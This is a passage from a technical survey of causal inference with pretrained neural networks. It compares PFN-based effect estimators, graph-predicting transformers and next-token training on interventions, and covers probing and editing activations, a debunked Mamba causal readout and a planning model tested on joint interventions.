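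If model A is true, only the last simulator leads to the right answer. If model C is true, the right answer is 0.5, and the last simulator leads to the answer furthest from it.

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argue for restricting which SCMs the simulator includes. They prove that if it includes SCMs that fit the observations but have a different effect from the true one, the network's answer won't converge to the truth unless the wrong effects cancel out on average. The answer of 0.6 when model A is true is an example of this failure. Their method, CausalFM, trains a separate network for each setting in which the effect is identifiable. The user decides which setting applies and specifies, for instance, which variable is an instrument.

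Some settings, such as the instrumental variable graph from the section on hidden common causes, need an extra assumption to make effects identifiable. For this graph, CausalFM assumes that the hidden cause adds to the outcome without changing the size of the treatment's effect.

The table gives the average error in the estimated effect for individuals with given covariates. In the first two rows, the covariates include all common causes.

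| Test | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten synthetic datasets | 0.557 | 0.586 | 0.515 | 0.563 |
| Jobs data with simulated outcomes | 0.528 | 0.482 | 0.478 | 0.652 |
| Instrument with two values | – | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| Continuous instrument | – | 0.675 | 0.579 | 0.516 |
| Front-door | – | 1.274 | 0.847 | 0.889 |

In the first two rows, the differences between the three pretrained models are small compared with the standard deviations (0.16 to 0.20). Do-PFN does clearly worse on the front-door test, where CausalFM is given the identity of the mediator and Do-PFN isn't.

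*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) reverses that result. On front-door data in the default setting, Do-PFN's error was 0.368 and CausalFM's was 0.551. A conventional method that applies the front-door formula with neural networks did better than both, with an error of 0.227. With measured common causes, Do-PFN was the least accurate of the three pretrained models in the default setting, with an error of 0.360, compared with 0.233 for CausalFM and 0.208 for CausalPFN. In the "severe" setting, CausalPFN's error rose to 0.451, while Do-PFN's rose only to 0.383. Using TabPFN for ordinary prediction inside a standard formula for treatment effects gave the lowest error in the default setting, 0.143.

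So neither kind of prior is consistently better, and little has been proved about performance on datasets of ordinary size. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) notes that earlier work on causal PFNs proved at most that the estimates converge to the right value.

### MACE-TNP: averaging over graphs

MACE-TNP answers a broader range of questions than Do-PFN because the user can set any variable to any number and ask about any other variable. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* also compares MACE-TNP's answers with exact calculations.

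The simplest test used two variables with a linear relationship and Gaussian noise. The simulator's assumptions about the noise made the direction of the arrow identifiable in one version of the test but not in the other. As the tables grew, MACE-TNP's predictions converged to the exact weighted average in both versions. This average matched the truth when the direction was identifiable, but when it wasn't, the predictions' distance from the truth levelled off above zero.

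Adding five interventional records to the table reduced this remaining error. In the example with models A and B, suppose an experimenter sets X to 1 in five trials and Y is 1 in four of them. The probability of model A rises from 50% to 72%, and the prediction rises from 0.65 to 0.72. More experiments would move the prediction toward 0.8 if A is true, or toward 0.5 if B is.

With three variables and an identifiable graph, MACE-TNP also learned to correctly adjust for the third variable when it was a common cause but not when it was a mediator, without being told which it was. When the experimenters hid the common cause, the error again stayed above zero no matter how many records they added.

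### Learning both outcomes of the same individual

Do-PFN is trained on only one outcome for each simulated individual, although the simulator could compute the outcomes both with and without treatment. Danisman and colleagues retrained Do-PFN and two similar models, CausalPFN and UWYK (which accepts partial knowledge of the graph), to predict the two outcomes together.

Seeing both outcomes makes effects easier to learn. If the outcomes have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ and correlation ρ, the variance of an individual's effect is

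σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

If the same individual's two outcomes each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.9, the effect, which is the difference between them, has a standard deviation of 4.5. If a network learns the outcomes from different individuals, the noise doesn't cancel, and the standard deviation is 14.1. With unlimited training, both approaches would give the same average effects, so the gain in accuracy comes from faster learning, not from new information about the system.

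On five datasets with partly simulated outcomes, Do-PFN's estimate of the average effect was typically off by 89% of the true value. Joint training reduced this to 31%. On simulated systems, joint training reduced the error in Do-PFN's estimates of effects for individuals with given covariates by 40% to 62% on average. It didn't help CausalPFN, whose error rose by up to 9%. CausalPFN's original training already removes much of the noise by using expected outcomes.

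The retrained models also predict how much the effect varies between individuals, which depends on the correlation ρ. On the six case studies, joint training improved the interval scores of Do-PFN and UWYK by 55% to 77%. These scores penalise intervals that are wide or miss the true effect. The original models did worse than the retrained ones even when Danisman and colleagues gave them the right correlation.

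But no experiment can measure this correlation. The first section gave two versions of model A that no experiment can distinguish. The correlation ρ is −1 if a single coin determines whether Y copies X, and 0 if two independent coins set the outcomes. A jointly trained network outputs whatever correlation its simulator associates with the data. In the case studies, ρ was close to 1 wherever Danisman and colleagues could compute it, as expected when the same noise is added to both outcomes.

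The test closest to a real one used pairs of twins, treating one twin's outcome as what would have happened to the other. Given one twin's outcome and one covariate, the jointly trained Do-PFN predicted the other twin's outcome with a mean squared error of 0.141. The original model's error was 0.206, averaged over the correlations compatible with the data. The original model could match the jointly trained one only if its assumed correlation fell mostly near 0.5 to 0.7, the range reported for these twins.

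### Predicting the graph instead

A pretrained network can also output a causal graph. In *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called CSIvA on simulated datasets paired with their true graphs. Unlike Do-PFN, CSIvA takes both observational and interventional records as input. Each record includes the index of the variable that the experimenter set, or −1 if there was no intervention.

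CSIvA predicts the graph one possible arrow at a time, using its earlier predictions. The loss is the negative log-probability of the true graph. As with Do-PFN, a perfect network would learn the exact probabilities implied by the simulator, here the probability of each graph given the data. If the data include enough interventions on every variable, only the true graph remains probable.

Accuracy improved almost steadily as the share of interventional records rose from zero to 100%. Hiding the intervention targets added less than one error per graph on average. The design does not prevent cycles, but Ke and colleagues found none in the graphs they checked.

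CSIvA trained only on random graphs, but it also did well on data generated from published networks. The table gives the number of errors.

| Method | Asia | Sachs | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIvA | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| ENCO | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| DCDI-DSF | 7 | 33 | 18 |
| No arrows | 8 | 17 | 25 |

DCDI-DSF's score of 33 matches its score on the real Sachs measurements in the previous section, so it may not come from the simulated data given to CSIvA. SDI, which isn't in the comparison, made no errors on Asia and six on Sachs, but it used far more samples.

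*DCD-PFN* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pretr

ains a network that helps recover graphs from observational data alone. The method returns a Markov equivalence class, so it leaves some edges undirected. On simulated systems of ten variables, its precision was 95% but its recall was only 29%.

### When the test data differ from the simulations

All these guarantees assume that the data come from the training simulator. The MACE-TNP experiments show what can happen when they don't. One version of the model was trained on smooth random functions drawn from Gaussian processes, another on functions computed by random neural networks, and a third on both. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of interventional data from three-variable systems.

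| Training functions | Tested on Gaussian processes | Tested on neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian processes | 563.9 | 608.3 |
| Neural networks | 678.0 | 527.9 |
| Both | 583.9 | 531.0 |
| Best method without pretraining | 628.5 | 588.0 |

When MACE-TNP was trained on the wrong kind of function, it performed worse than the best method that fits each dataset separately. Training it on both kinds recovered most of the lost performance. This works if the developers know roughly which functions to expect, but real datasets don't come with that information.

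On the real Sachs protein data, a version of MACE-TNP trained only on simulations scored 998.9 on average over five interventions. DECI, which fits its networks to each dataset, scored 1,000.9. The uncertainty in both figures is over 100, so the difference is too small to separate the two methods. The result is encouraging for a network trained without protein data, but it doesn't show that pretraining gives better predictions.

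CSIvA's developers also varied the simulator. No single setting for its mechanisms worked best under all test conditions, so they chose a compromise before testing on the published networks.

TICL trains on artificial data from graphs that fit the dataset at hand, so it doesn't need a simulator chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues start from a graph proposed by another algorithm, then repeatedly add, remove or reverse an arrow, re-estimate the affected mechanisms, and keep or reject the change depending on the fit. By default, this produces 400 training graphs. The classifier is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so TICL is not a neural method.

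To test whether the tailored data mattered, they trained the same classifier on random graphs instead. It did worse on every measure. They also compared TICL with AVICI, a pretrained transformer that, like CSIvA, outputs graphs. The number of errors on four published networks was as follows:

| Method | Earthquake | Survey | Asia | Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| AVICI | 3 | 8 | 7 | 37 |

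AVICI was given the intervention targets, whereas TICL had to infer them. On the Sachs data, AVICI made more than twice as many errors as a graph with no arrows. A likely reason is a mismatch between its training simulations and these networks, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues couldn't include CSIvA because its code was inaccessible.

TICL needs new simulations and a new classifier for every dataset, so it lacks the main convenience of pretraining. Its results also depend on how closely the sampled graphs resemble the true one, and the extra training doesn't always improve on a simpler search. On the 48-variable Barley network, TICL made 55 errors, while BLIP, one of the algorithms that can supply its starting graph, made 39 by itself.

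## A next-token transformer trained on descriptions of interventions

Do-PFN is trained to predict the results of simulated interventions. Language models have the more general task of predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or a number) in a text. But text often describes what people did and what happened next, so a network might learn about causes just by learning to continue it. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) tested this idea by training a transformer on text in an artificial language that describes interventions on small SCMs. The network learned to answer counterfactual queries about 1,000 SCMs for which the text contained experimental results but no queries with answers.

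### Pearl's argument and the replies

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that machine learning systems can't predict the effects of actions they have not encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes, because they only fit observed data. On this view, a better training objective doesn't help, because a system that optimises any property of the observed data stays at association, the lowest level of the causal hierarchy.

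Pearl revised part of this argument after ChatGPT appeared. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he accepted that the restriction no longer holds for language models, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". Pearl had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which two soldiers always shoot on a signal. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the prisoner would still have died if the first soldier had not fired. But Pearl maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own and would need the same prompting again for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

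In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) made a similar objection. A scientist can discover that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, while a language model can learn the same fact from an encyclopedia. They call this a possible loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the data then contain the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly by reciting such facts. This would explain why the models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since text also contains false statements.

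Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that passive data need not be observational, because a network that only reads can still read about interventions. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then reasons about what eating a cake might do. To predict such text well, a network may have to learn both the causal structure and how to reason with it.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) had earlier supported a related claim about learning to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, they trained a network to imitate records of an expert who intervened on each of five variables and then chose the best action for raising one of them. Variable D never affected variable E in the training systems, but in the test systems it was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence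 to E. The network still achieved close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched four simpler rules, including two based on correlations. However, it had to experiment on each test system itself, because observing the system was not enough. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network never intervenes, so all its information about a system comes from the training text.

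### An artificial language about 59,049 systems

Each of their SCMs has four variables, and each variable can depend only on earlier ones:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, summed over i < j

Here Uⱼ is Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1, wⱼⱼ is a constant, and wᵢⱼ is the effect of Vᵢ on Vⱼ. The four constants and six effects can each be −1, 0 or 1, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte used all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 resulting SCMs.

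The language has two kinds of string, and both identify the SCM by four letters, such as A R T Q. The letters are arbitrary labels, so the network can't work out the weights from them. A data string lists up to two interventions, each setting a variable to a random value between −5 and 5, and then gives one noisy sample from the altered system. An inference string is a solved counterfactual query. It lists one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the exact mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had.

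As an example of a solved query, suppose that V₂ = V₁ + U₂ and V₃ = V₂ + U₃. Someone observes V₁ = 0.8 and V₂ = 1.1 and asks what would have happened if V₁ had been −1. The noise in V₂ must have been 0.3, so V₂ would have been −0.7, with a standard deviation of zero. Nobody observed V₃, so its noise is unknown, and the answer for V₃ is a mean of −0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A data string for the same intervention would be generated with new noise for V₂, so V₂ would average −1 across such strings. Data strings therefore never show how to carry the noise over from the observed case.

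The transformer had 12 layers and trained for 300 epochs. Each epoch contained about 1.2 million strings, with ten of each kind for most SCMs. For 1,000 SCMs chosen at random, the network saw only data strings.

### Queries about systems without solved examples

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then gave the network 10,000 counterfactual queries and compared its answers with the exact ones. The baseline gives the same average answer to every query. The table shows the mean absolute errors.

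| Strings seen in training | Error in the mean: baseline | Error in the mean: network | Error in the standard deviation: baseline | Error in the standard deviation: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and inference | 2.340 | 0.017 | 0.153 | 0.000 |
| Data only | 2.237 | 0.016 | 0.156 | 0.001 |

Numbers in the language have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 would result if about one answer in six were off by 0.1. The baseline is very weak, but the errors are so small that a stronger one would hardly change the conclusion. The figure for the second group is less precise, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.030. If the queries covered all the SCMs evenly, only about 170 queries concerned this group.

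The network can't have memorized these answers, because the training text contained no solved queries about the 1,000 SCMs. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have combined the structure of each SCM, which it learned from the data strings, with a procedure for counterfactual inference, which it learned from the solved queries about other SCMs. It also could not have answered accurately by ignoring the observed case. The program drew the observations between −5 and 5 without regard to the SCM, so many queries describe cases with far more noise than the SCM normally produces. An answer that left this noise out would often be wrong by several units.

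This is evidence against the strongest version of the parrot hypothesis, that a network can only repeat causal answers from its training data. A weaker version could still be true, because the training data included a very large number of solved queries about similar systems.

The training data contained no questions of this type about these SCMs, but it did include most of the interventions. If the program generated new strings in every epoch, the network saw 3,000 data strings for each SCM, with interventions on every variable and every pair of variables. The results therefore don't show whether the network could predict the effects of intervening on a variable, or a combination of variables, that was never intervened on in the training data.

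### Reading and editing the activations

Near-perfect answers suggest that the network represents the weights of each SCM somewhere. To look for them, Butkus and Kriegeskorte used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activations. The probes used the activations at the last of the four identifying letters to predict whether a given weight was −1, 0 or 1. They were trained on 57,049 SCMs and tested on 1,000 others. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

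The table gives each weight's accuracy in the layer where its probe did best.

| | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | V₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Effect of V₁ | – | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Effect of V₂ | – | – | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Effect of V₃ | – | – | – | 0.69 |

In the first layer, all the probes were close to chance, as expected if the letters are arbitrary. Most of the weights became readable from about the fifth layer on, so the network seems to look up what it has learned about an SCM as it processes the label.

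The probes' accuracies are uneven, and those for the six effects, which correspond to the arrows in the causal graph, were right only 65% to 77% of the time. The network answers queries too accurately to lack the information the probes missed. It may hold some of it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or retrieve it later, when the query requires it. It may also store other quantities alongside the separate weights, such as averages. The constant in V₁ is the average of V₁, whereas the average of V₄ can depend on all ten weights. If the network stored averages, the constant in V₁ would be easy to read and the constant in V₄ hard, as in the table.

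A probe can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. The activations might contain a weight that the network doesn't use to produce the answer, just as X and Y in model C from the first section are correlated although neither affects the other. To test whether the network uses the weight, one has to intervene on the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte did this for the SCM labelled A R T Q, in which V₁ has no effect on V₂. The query was what would have happened if V₃ had been 0.9, given the observations V₁ = −0.8 and V₄ = −0.3. While the network processed the query, they adjusted its third-layer activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded an effect of 1 instead of 0. If the network uses this representation, its answers should then match those for an SCM with an arrow from V₁ to V₂. The answers for V₁ and V₃ should stay the same, since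 V₁ comes first in the causal order and the query sets V₃, but the answer for V₂ should change. After the edit, the network's predictions matched the exact answers for the altered SCM.

The edit is stronger evidence than the probes because it tests a specific causal prediction. Randomly damaging the activations would also change the output, but it would be very unlikely to produce the right answers for a different SCM. Oddly, the probe for this weight was only 40% accurate in the third layer. Later layers may still respond to the direction the probe found, even though the network has not yet encoded the information there. The example shows that such an edit can work, but not how often it does.

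*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a stricter form of this test for a transformer that tracks several separate factors. The test changes the activations for one factor, adjusting the edit so that it can't directly alter how the network encodes the others. It then compares the output with exact predictions for three cases: an edit that has no effect, a change in that factor alone, and a switch to an unrelated sequence. The third comparison checks whether the edit moved the network to a different state altogether instead of changing one part of it.

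### Why this agrees with the hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what data from one level can determine about the next when the learner makes no assumptions. This experiment doesn't meet those conditions because the data strings describe interventions, the SCMs all belong to a narrow family, and the inference strings contain solved counterfactual queries.

The solved queries matter because even unlimited experiments need not determine counterfactuals. If the noise in V₂ = V₁ + U₂ changed sign whenever V₁ was negative, every data string would be as probable as before, but the answer to the earlier query would be V₂ = −1.3 instead of −0.7. The network outputs −0.7 because the noise never changes sign in the solved queries about other SCMs. If the 1,000 SCMs without solved queries had followed a different rule, the network's answers would have been wrong, with no sign of a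 problem. Do-PFN depends on its simulator in the same way.

The family of SCMs also makes the causal structure unusually easy to learn. An arrow can only run from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, so the network never has to choose between X → Y and Y → X, which is the central difficulty for SDI and DCDI. No hidden common causes affect the variables. Under these conditions, ordinary regression on observational data alone would recover every weight. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network needed the interventions to learn the SCMs. Replacing the data strings with the same number of purely observational ones could test whether it did.

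Restricting the weights to three values helps too. If an experimenter sets V₁ to 3, the average of V₂ depends on one constant and one effect. These have nine possible combinations, each giving a different average, from −4 to 4 in steps of 1. The noise is small relative to these steps, so a single sample identifies the right combination about 90% of the time. In real systems, effects can be any size and many relationships are not linear.

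The variables' names reveal the causal order even when a string lists them in a different order. Ordinary text has no such labels and often mentions an effect before its cause. *CausalNTP* (2026) studies this problem in simulated systems, using text that presents the variables either in causal order or in another order. Plain next-token training did not reliably produce causal predictors with either kind of text, and performance suffered in both cases when the order differed between training and use. The paper proposes training the network to make its predictions from text in other orders match its predictions from text in causal order.

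In a thread about the paper, Butkus (2025) says it remains an open question whether the findings extend to more complex causal structures and to real language models. The experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce a usable causal model under favourable conditions, which the strong version of Pearl's 2018 claim appeared to rule out. It doesn't show that any particular language model has one, so it doesn't resolve Pearl's doubt about ChatGPT.

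### Counterfactuals from examples in the prompt

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network stores information about each SCM in its parameters, so it would have no information about an SCM whose label was absent from training. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) studied whether a transformer can instead answer counterfactual queries about a new system from examples in its prompt, without further training.

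The prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), all produced by the same function y = f(x, u) but with different noise u. It then points to one of these pairs, (xⱼ, yⱼ), and gives a new value x′. The network has to predict what y would have been in that case if x had been x′. As before, the noise has to carry over from the observed case.

In a linear system, y = βx + u, the answer is

y′ = yⱼ + β(x′ − xⱼ)

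Suppose the examples show that β is 2, and the chosen pair is x = 1 and y = 2.3. If x had been 4, y would have been 2.3 + 2 × 3 = 8.3. A network that ignored the noise would answer 8. Since u does not appear in the formula, the network doesn't have to represent the noise explicitly. It can estimate β from all the examples and then apply the formula to the chosen pair. Transformers can learn to do this in such controlled tasks.

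In this experiment, the network has to infer a new system from the examples in the prompt, but the system has only one cause and one effect, and the prompt makes clear which is which. In the other experiment, the network has to learn a graph of four variables, but it can do so over the whole of training. In both experiments, the training examples determine how the network treats noise. The examples in the prompt can't distinguish noise that keeps its sign from noise that flips it.

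### An apparent causal readout that failed its controls

Researchers can also look for causal structure inside a trained network without using probes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* reports that when a transformer forecasts several time series, the sensitivity of its forecasts to each past input reveals the causal graph. The paper proves this under standard identifiability conditions, and in its tests the method did much better than leading alternatives.

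Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, started from a similar idea and ended up rejecting it. They trained Mamba, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict the next values of several time series. One matrix, W_in, carries the current values into the network, and another, W_out, turns its internal state into a forecast. They multiplied the two and ignored the signs:

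S = |W_out W_in|

They read the entry in row i and column j as the strength of the arrow from variable j to variable i. In early experiments, this readout recovered the graph well, and adding interventional data seemed to improve its results more than those of a standard method. The graph shows Granger causality, in which j causes i if past values of j improve the prediction of i. A hidden common cause can produce that pattern even if j has no effect on i.

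They then tested the claim with five sets of controls. Most of the scores are AUROC values, where 1 means every true arrow ranks above every absent one and 0.5 is chance.

A linear network of the same capacity matched or beat Mamba on all six simulated datasets. On one chaotic system of three variables, the linear network scored 0.94 and Mamba scored 0.52. Lade and colleagues conclude that the readout amounted to no more than a linear regression of each value on the previous ones.

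They next compared the readout with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak effects to zero, and with other tuned regressions. The readout found a better graph than the best regression in 6 of 48 settings, and its network never made better forecasts. On a set of nonlinear simulations with 20 variables, Lasso scored 0.98 and the readout 0.73.

The third set of controls used climate records, share prices and Lorenz-96, a standard model of atmospheric dynamics whose true graph is known. On Lorenz-96, the classical methods PCMCI and Granger scored 0.986 and 0.979, while Mamba's readout scored 0.722. On the climate data, the ranking depended on which arrows counted as true. The original list of true arrows included two between El Niño temperatures and an air-pressure index that measures the same phenomenon with the opposite sign. Removing them left only three true arrows. Granger then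 fell from first place (0.819) to last (0.605), and Mamba's readout rose from fourth to first.

Lade and colleagues found that about 60% of the apparent benefit of interventional data came from having more records. The benefit was statistically the strongest result, appearing in all 12 settings with p-values below 0.00001, but the original comparison was between observational data and the same data plus interventional records. When they added a comparison with equal amounts of data, the readout's own gain from interventions shrank to between 0.03 and 0.05.

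The readout's remaining advantage depended on an unusual kind of intervention, which gave the target a new random value at every time step. With interventions that held the target constant, as in do(X = c), the advantage was significant in only 3 of the 12 settings and averaged 0.002. With interventions that added noise to the target, it was significant in 6 of the 12 and averaged 0.008.

Finally, they checked whether the remaining gain was specific to the neural network. With equal amounts of data, the readout gained between 0.026 and 0.054 from the random interventions. Granger's method gained more than the readout, 0.040 with 20 variables and 0.095 with 30. Lasso was the exception, because it fits a separate equation for each variable, and records in which an intervention had replaced a variable's mechanism distorted that variable's equation. SDI and DCDI avoid this problem by leaving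 the intervened variable's term out of the score. The advantage over Lasso therefore came from being less affected by the corrupted records, rather than from extracting causal information from them.

A few narrow findings still held. In one setting with mildly nonlinear relationships, the readout beat the best regression by 0.121 on average, and it gained about 0.07 more than Lasso from additional observations in larger systems. Lade and colleagues do not recommend the readout as a method of causal discovery. They also point out that increasing the number of runs from 5 to 20 had not exposed the error, because it made the estimate more precise but left the sample sizes unequal.

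These results don't refute *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, because that paper measures how the whole network responds to its inputs, while the product of two matrices leaves out everything between them. They do show which comparisons are needed to test such a claim. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's evidence is stronger than the original readout, which shows only a resemblance to the true graph. Their network answered queries about SCMs for which it had seen no solutions, and editing its representation changed its answers in the predicted way.

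## Predicting two interventions at once after training on one at a time

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's training text probably included experiments on every pair of variables, so their results couldn't show whether a network can predict combinations of interventions absent from its training data. Madapathi (2026) tested this in *Outcome-Aware Agents* with AC-LSCM (Action-Conditioned Latent Structural Causal Model), which has one network per variable and learns a sparse causal graph. After training on interventions that set one variable at a time, AC-LSCM predicted the results of setting two variables at once more accurately than three networks without causal structure did.

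### The systems and the task

The seven simulated systems change in discrete steps. Five have 10 variables and 8 to 15 arrows, and two have 20 variables and 56 or 66 arrows. Each variable depends on the values of its causes one step earlier:

zᵢ(t+1) = tanh(Σ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t)) + noise

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1 before the noise is added. Because causes always come before effects, AC-LSCM needs no constraint against cycles. It starts with every possible arrow, and a penalty removes those that don't improve its predictions.

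The training data contained 10,000 steps from each system. At about half of these steps, the simulator set one randomly chosen variable to a random value between −1.5 and 1.5.

In the test, a planning program uses the trained model to choose among six actions. It simulates each action for three steps and rejects any predicted to push a "safety variable" past a limit. It then picks the remaining action with the best predicted result for a "goal variable", or does nothing if none remain. The safety variable is always the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the model has to predict indirect effects. Each action sets one variable in one version of the test and two in the other, always to values within the training range.

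Madapathi scored each planner by its "normalised excess violations":

(violation rate − oracle's rate) / (no-model rate − oracle's rate)

The oracle plans with the true equations, and the no-model planner plans as if actions change nothing. In one system, the oracle violated the limit in 3.7% of cases, the no-model planner in 37.7% and AC-LSCM in 7.6%, so AC-LSCM scored 0.11.

The three comparison models were a variational autoencoder (VAE) that compresses the state before predicting the next one, a recurrent network modelled on the Dreamer system, and a small transformer. All three receive the action as an extra input and have to learn what it does. Madapathi also tested each one with a "do-wrapper", which applies the intervention from outside the model. The wrapper has the model predict the next state without any action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and lets the model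 continue from there. This is exactly right in these systems because an intervention can't affect other variables until the following step.

### When an ordinary network is enough

A network that takes the state and the action as inputs can learn the right interventional distribution without a built-in causal model, as long as it receives the full state, nothing hidden affects both the choice of action and the outcome, and the data cover the relevant states and actions. Here the simulator chose the training actions at random, so no hidden cause could influence them. With enough data, an ordinary network should therefore predict the effects of single-variable actions well.

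The training data contain no interventions on two variables at once. A system of 20 variables has 190 pairs of targets, and each pair can take many combinations of values. A model with a separate mechanism for each variable only has to learn 20 functions. To predict a new combination, it replaces the mechanisms of both targets and leaves the other 18 unchanged.

Even with separate mechanisms, the training data need to cover the combinations of inputs that the model will be queried on. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have no causes and Y = tanh(X₁ + X₂). In training, the simulator sets at most one of them at a time, and the other stays near 0. Setting either one to 1 gives Y = 0.76 on average. A network that learned tanh(X₁) + tanh(X₂) would fit these data almost perfectly, but with both set to 1 it would predict 1.52 instead of the correct 0.96. Knowing the graph doesn't prevent this error, because the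 network for Y has to extrapolate.

### Results on familiar and unseen actions

AC-LSCM recovered the exact graph in all 15 runs on the 10-variable systems. On the 20-variable systems it missed two to four arrows and added no false ones. The table gives the normalised excess violations, where lower is better.

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
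|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-LSCM | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| AC-LSCM without the sparsity penalty | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| VAE with wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Dreamer-style | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Dreamer-style with wrapper | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Transformer with wrapper | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

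AC-LSCM's lead over the VAE with the wrapper was within the noise on familiar single-variable actions in the smaller systems, where it was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. On unseen pairs of actions, it scored 0.18 against the VAE's 0.28 and was safer in 13 of the 15 runs.

Adding the wrapper alone removed about half of the VAE's disadvantage on unseen pairs of interventions in the smaller systems. Much of the disadvantage therefore arose because the network had not learned what intervening on two variables does, and a designer can fix that without a causal graph. Most of AC-LSCM's remaining advantage came from sparsity. Without the sparsity penalty, it kept every arrow in its graph and did hardly better than the VAE with the wrapper.

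After only 500 training steps, the penalty had not yet removed any arrows, but AC-LSCM still scored 0.29 on unseen pairs, compared with 0.48 for the best model without the wrapper. The wrapper reduced the VAE's disadvantage to about 0.09. At this size, the advantage came from using a separate network for each variable and handling actions correctly.

AC-LSCM also had a lower three-step prediction error in all 396 paired comparisons. The comparisons covered both kinds of action, three amounts of training data, and the other models with and without the wrapper. They reuse 33 trained copies of AC-LSCM, so they are not independent.

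Even when given the true graph, AC-LSCM scored 0.16 on unseen pairs in the smaller systems and 0.36 in the larger ones. Much of the remaining error therefore came from imprecise mechanisms and noisy measurements. The set-up also suited AC-LSCM unusually well because the true systems had the same form as the model, with delayed effects, additive noise and known targets. The results for 20 variables come from only two graphs, and Madapathi did not tune the comparison models for this study.

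### The withdrawn 36-fold improvement

An earlier version of the study reported that AC-LSCM violated the safety limit in 0.5% of cases and a transformer in 18.0%. Madapathi withdrew this claim after rerunning the experiments and finding two problems.

The original model had learned an empty graph in every run. Its structural Hamming distance on one 10-variable system was 8 because that system has 8 arrows and the model found none of them, but the earlier version presented the 8 as a precise result. The program started every arrow at the threshold for keeping it, and the penalties on arrows and cycles then pushed them all below it. The mask also took values between 0 and 1 during training, so the networks could partly compensate as an arrow shrank. Brouillard and colleagues suspected the same problem when they tried such a mask in DCDI.

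The task was also unsuitable because every action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly. A model only had to predict that a variable set to a value would take roughly that value, which requires no graph. The unsafe values ran from 1.6 to 2.5, but the training values went no higher than 1.5, so the transformer was failing to extrapolate to larger numbers. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside the training range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

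The VAE and the Dreamer-style network had appeared to fail because the original program compared the safety limit with their internal values instead of their predictions for the measured variables. With the correct comparison, neither violated the limit.

### Two single interventions that don't determine the joint effect

Hidden common causes can make joint effects impossible to predict, even with unlimited data on each intervention separately. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (Saengkyongam and Silva, 2020) gives an example with two treatments, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y. All variables are 0 or 1, and a hidden coin flip U, taken here to be fair, affects all three. X₁ equals U, and X₂ is 1 exactly when X₁ and U are both 1. In one model, Y is 1 exactly when X₁, X₂ and U are all 1. In the other, Y is 1 exactly when X₂ and U are both 1, regardless of X₁.

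| Experiment | P(Y=1) if Y needs X₁, X₂ and U | P(Y=1) if Y needs only X₂ and U |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ set to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ set to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ set to 0 and X₂ set to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two models give the same joint distribution of the three measured variables in every row but the last. They differ only when X₁ is 0 while X₂ and U are 1, and no single intervention produces that combination. If an experimenter sets X₂ to 1, the units with X₁ = 0 are exactly those with U = 0, so Y is 0 in both models.

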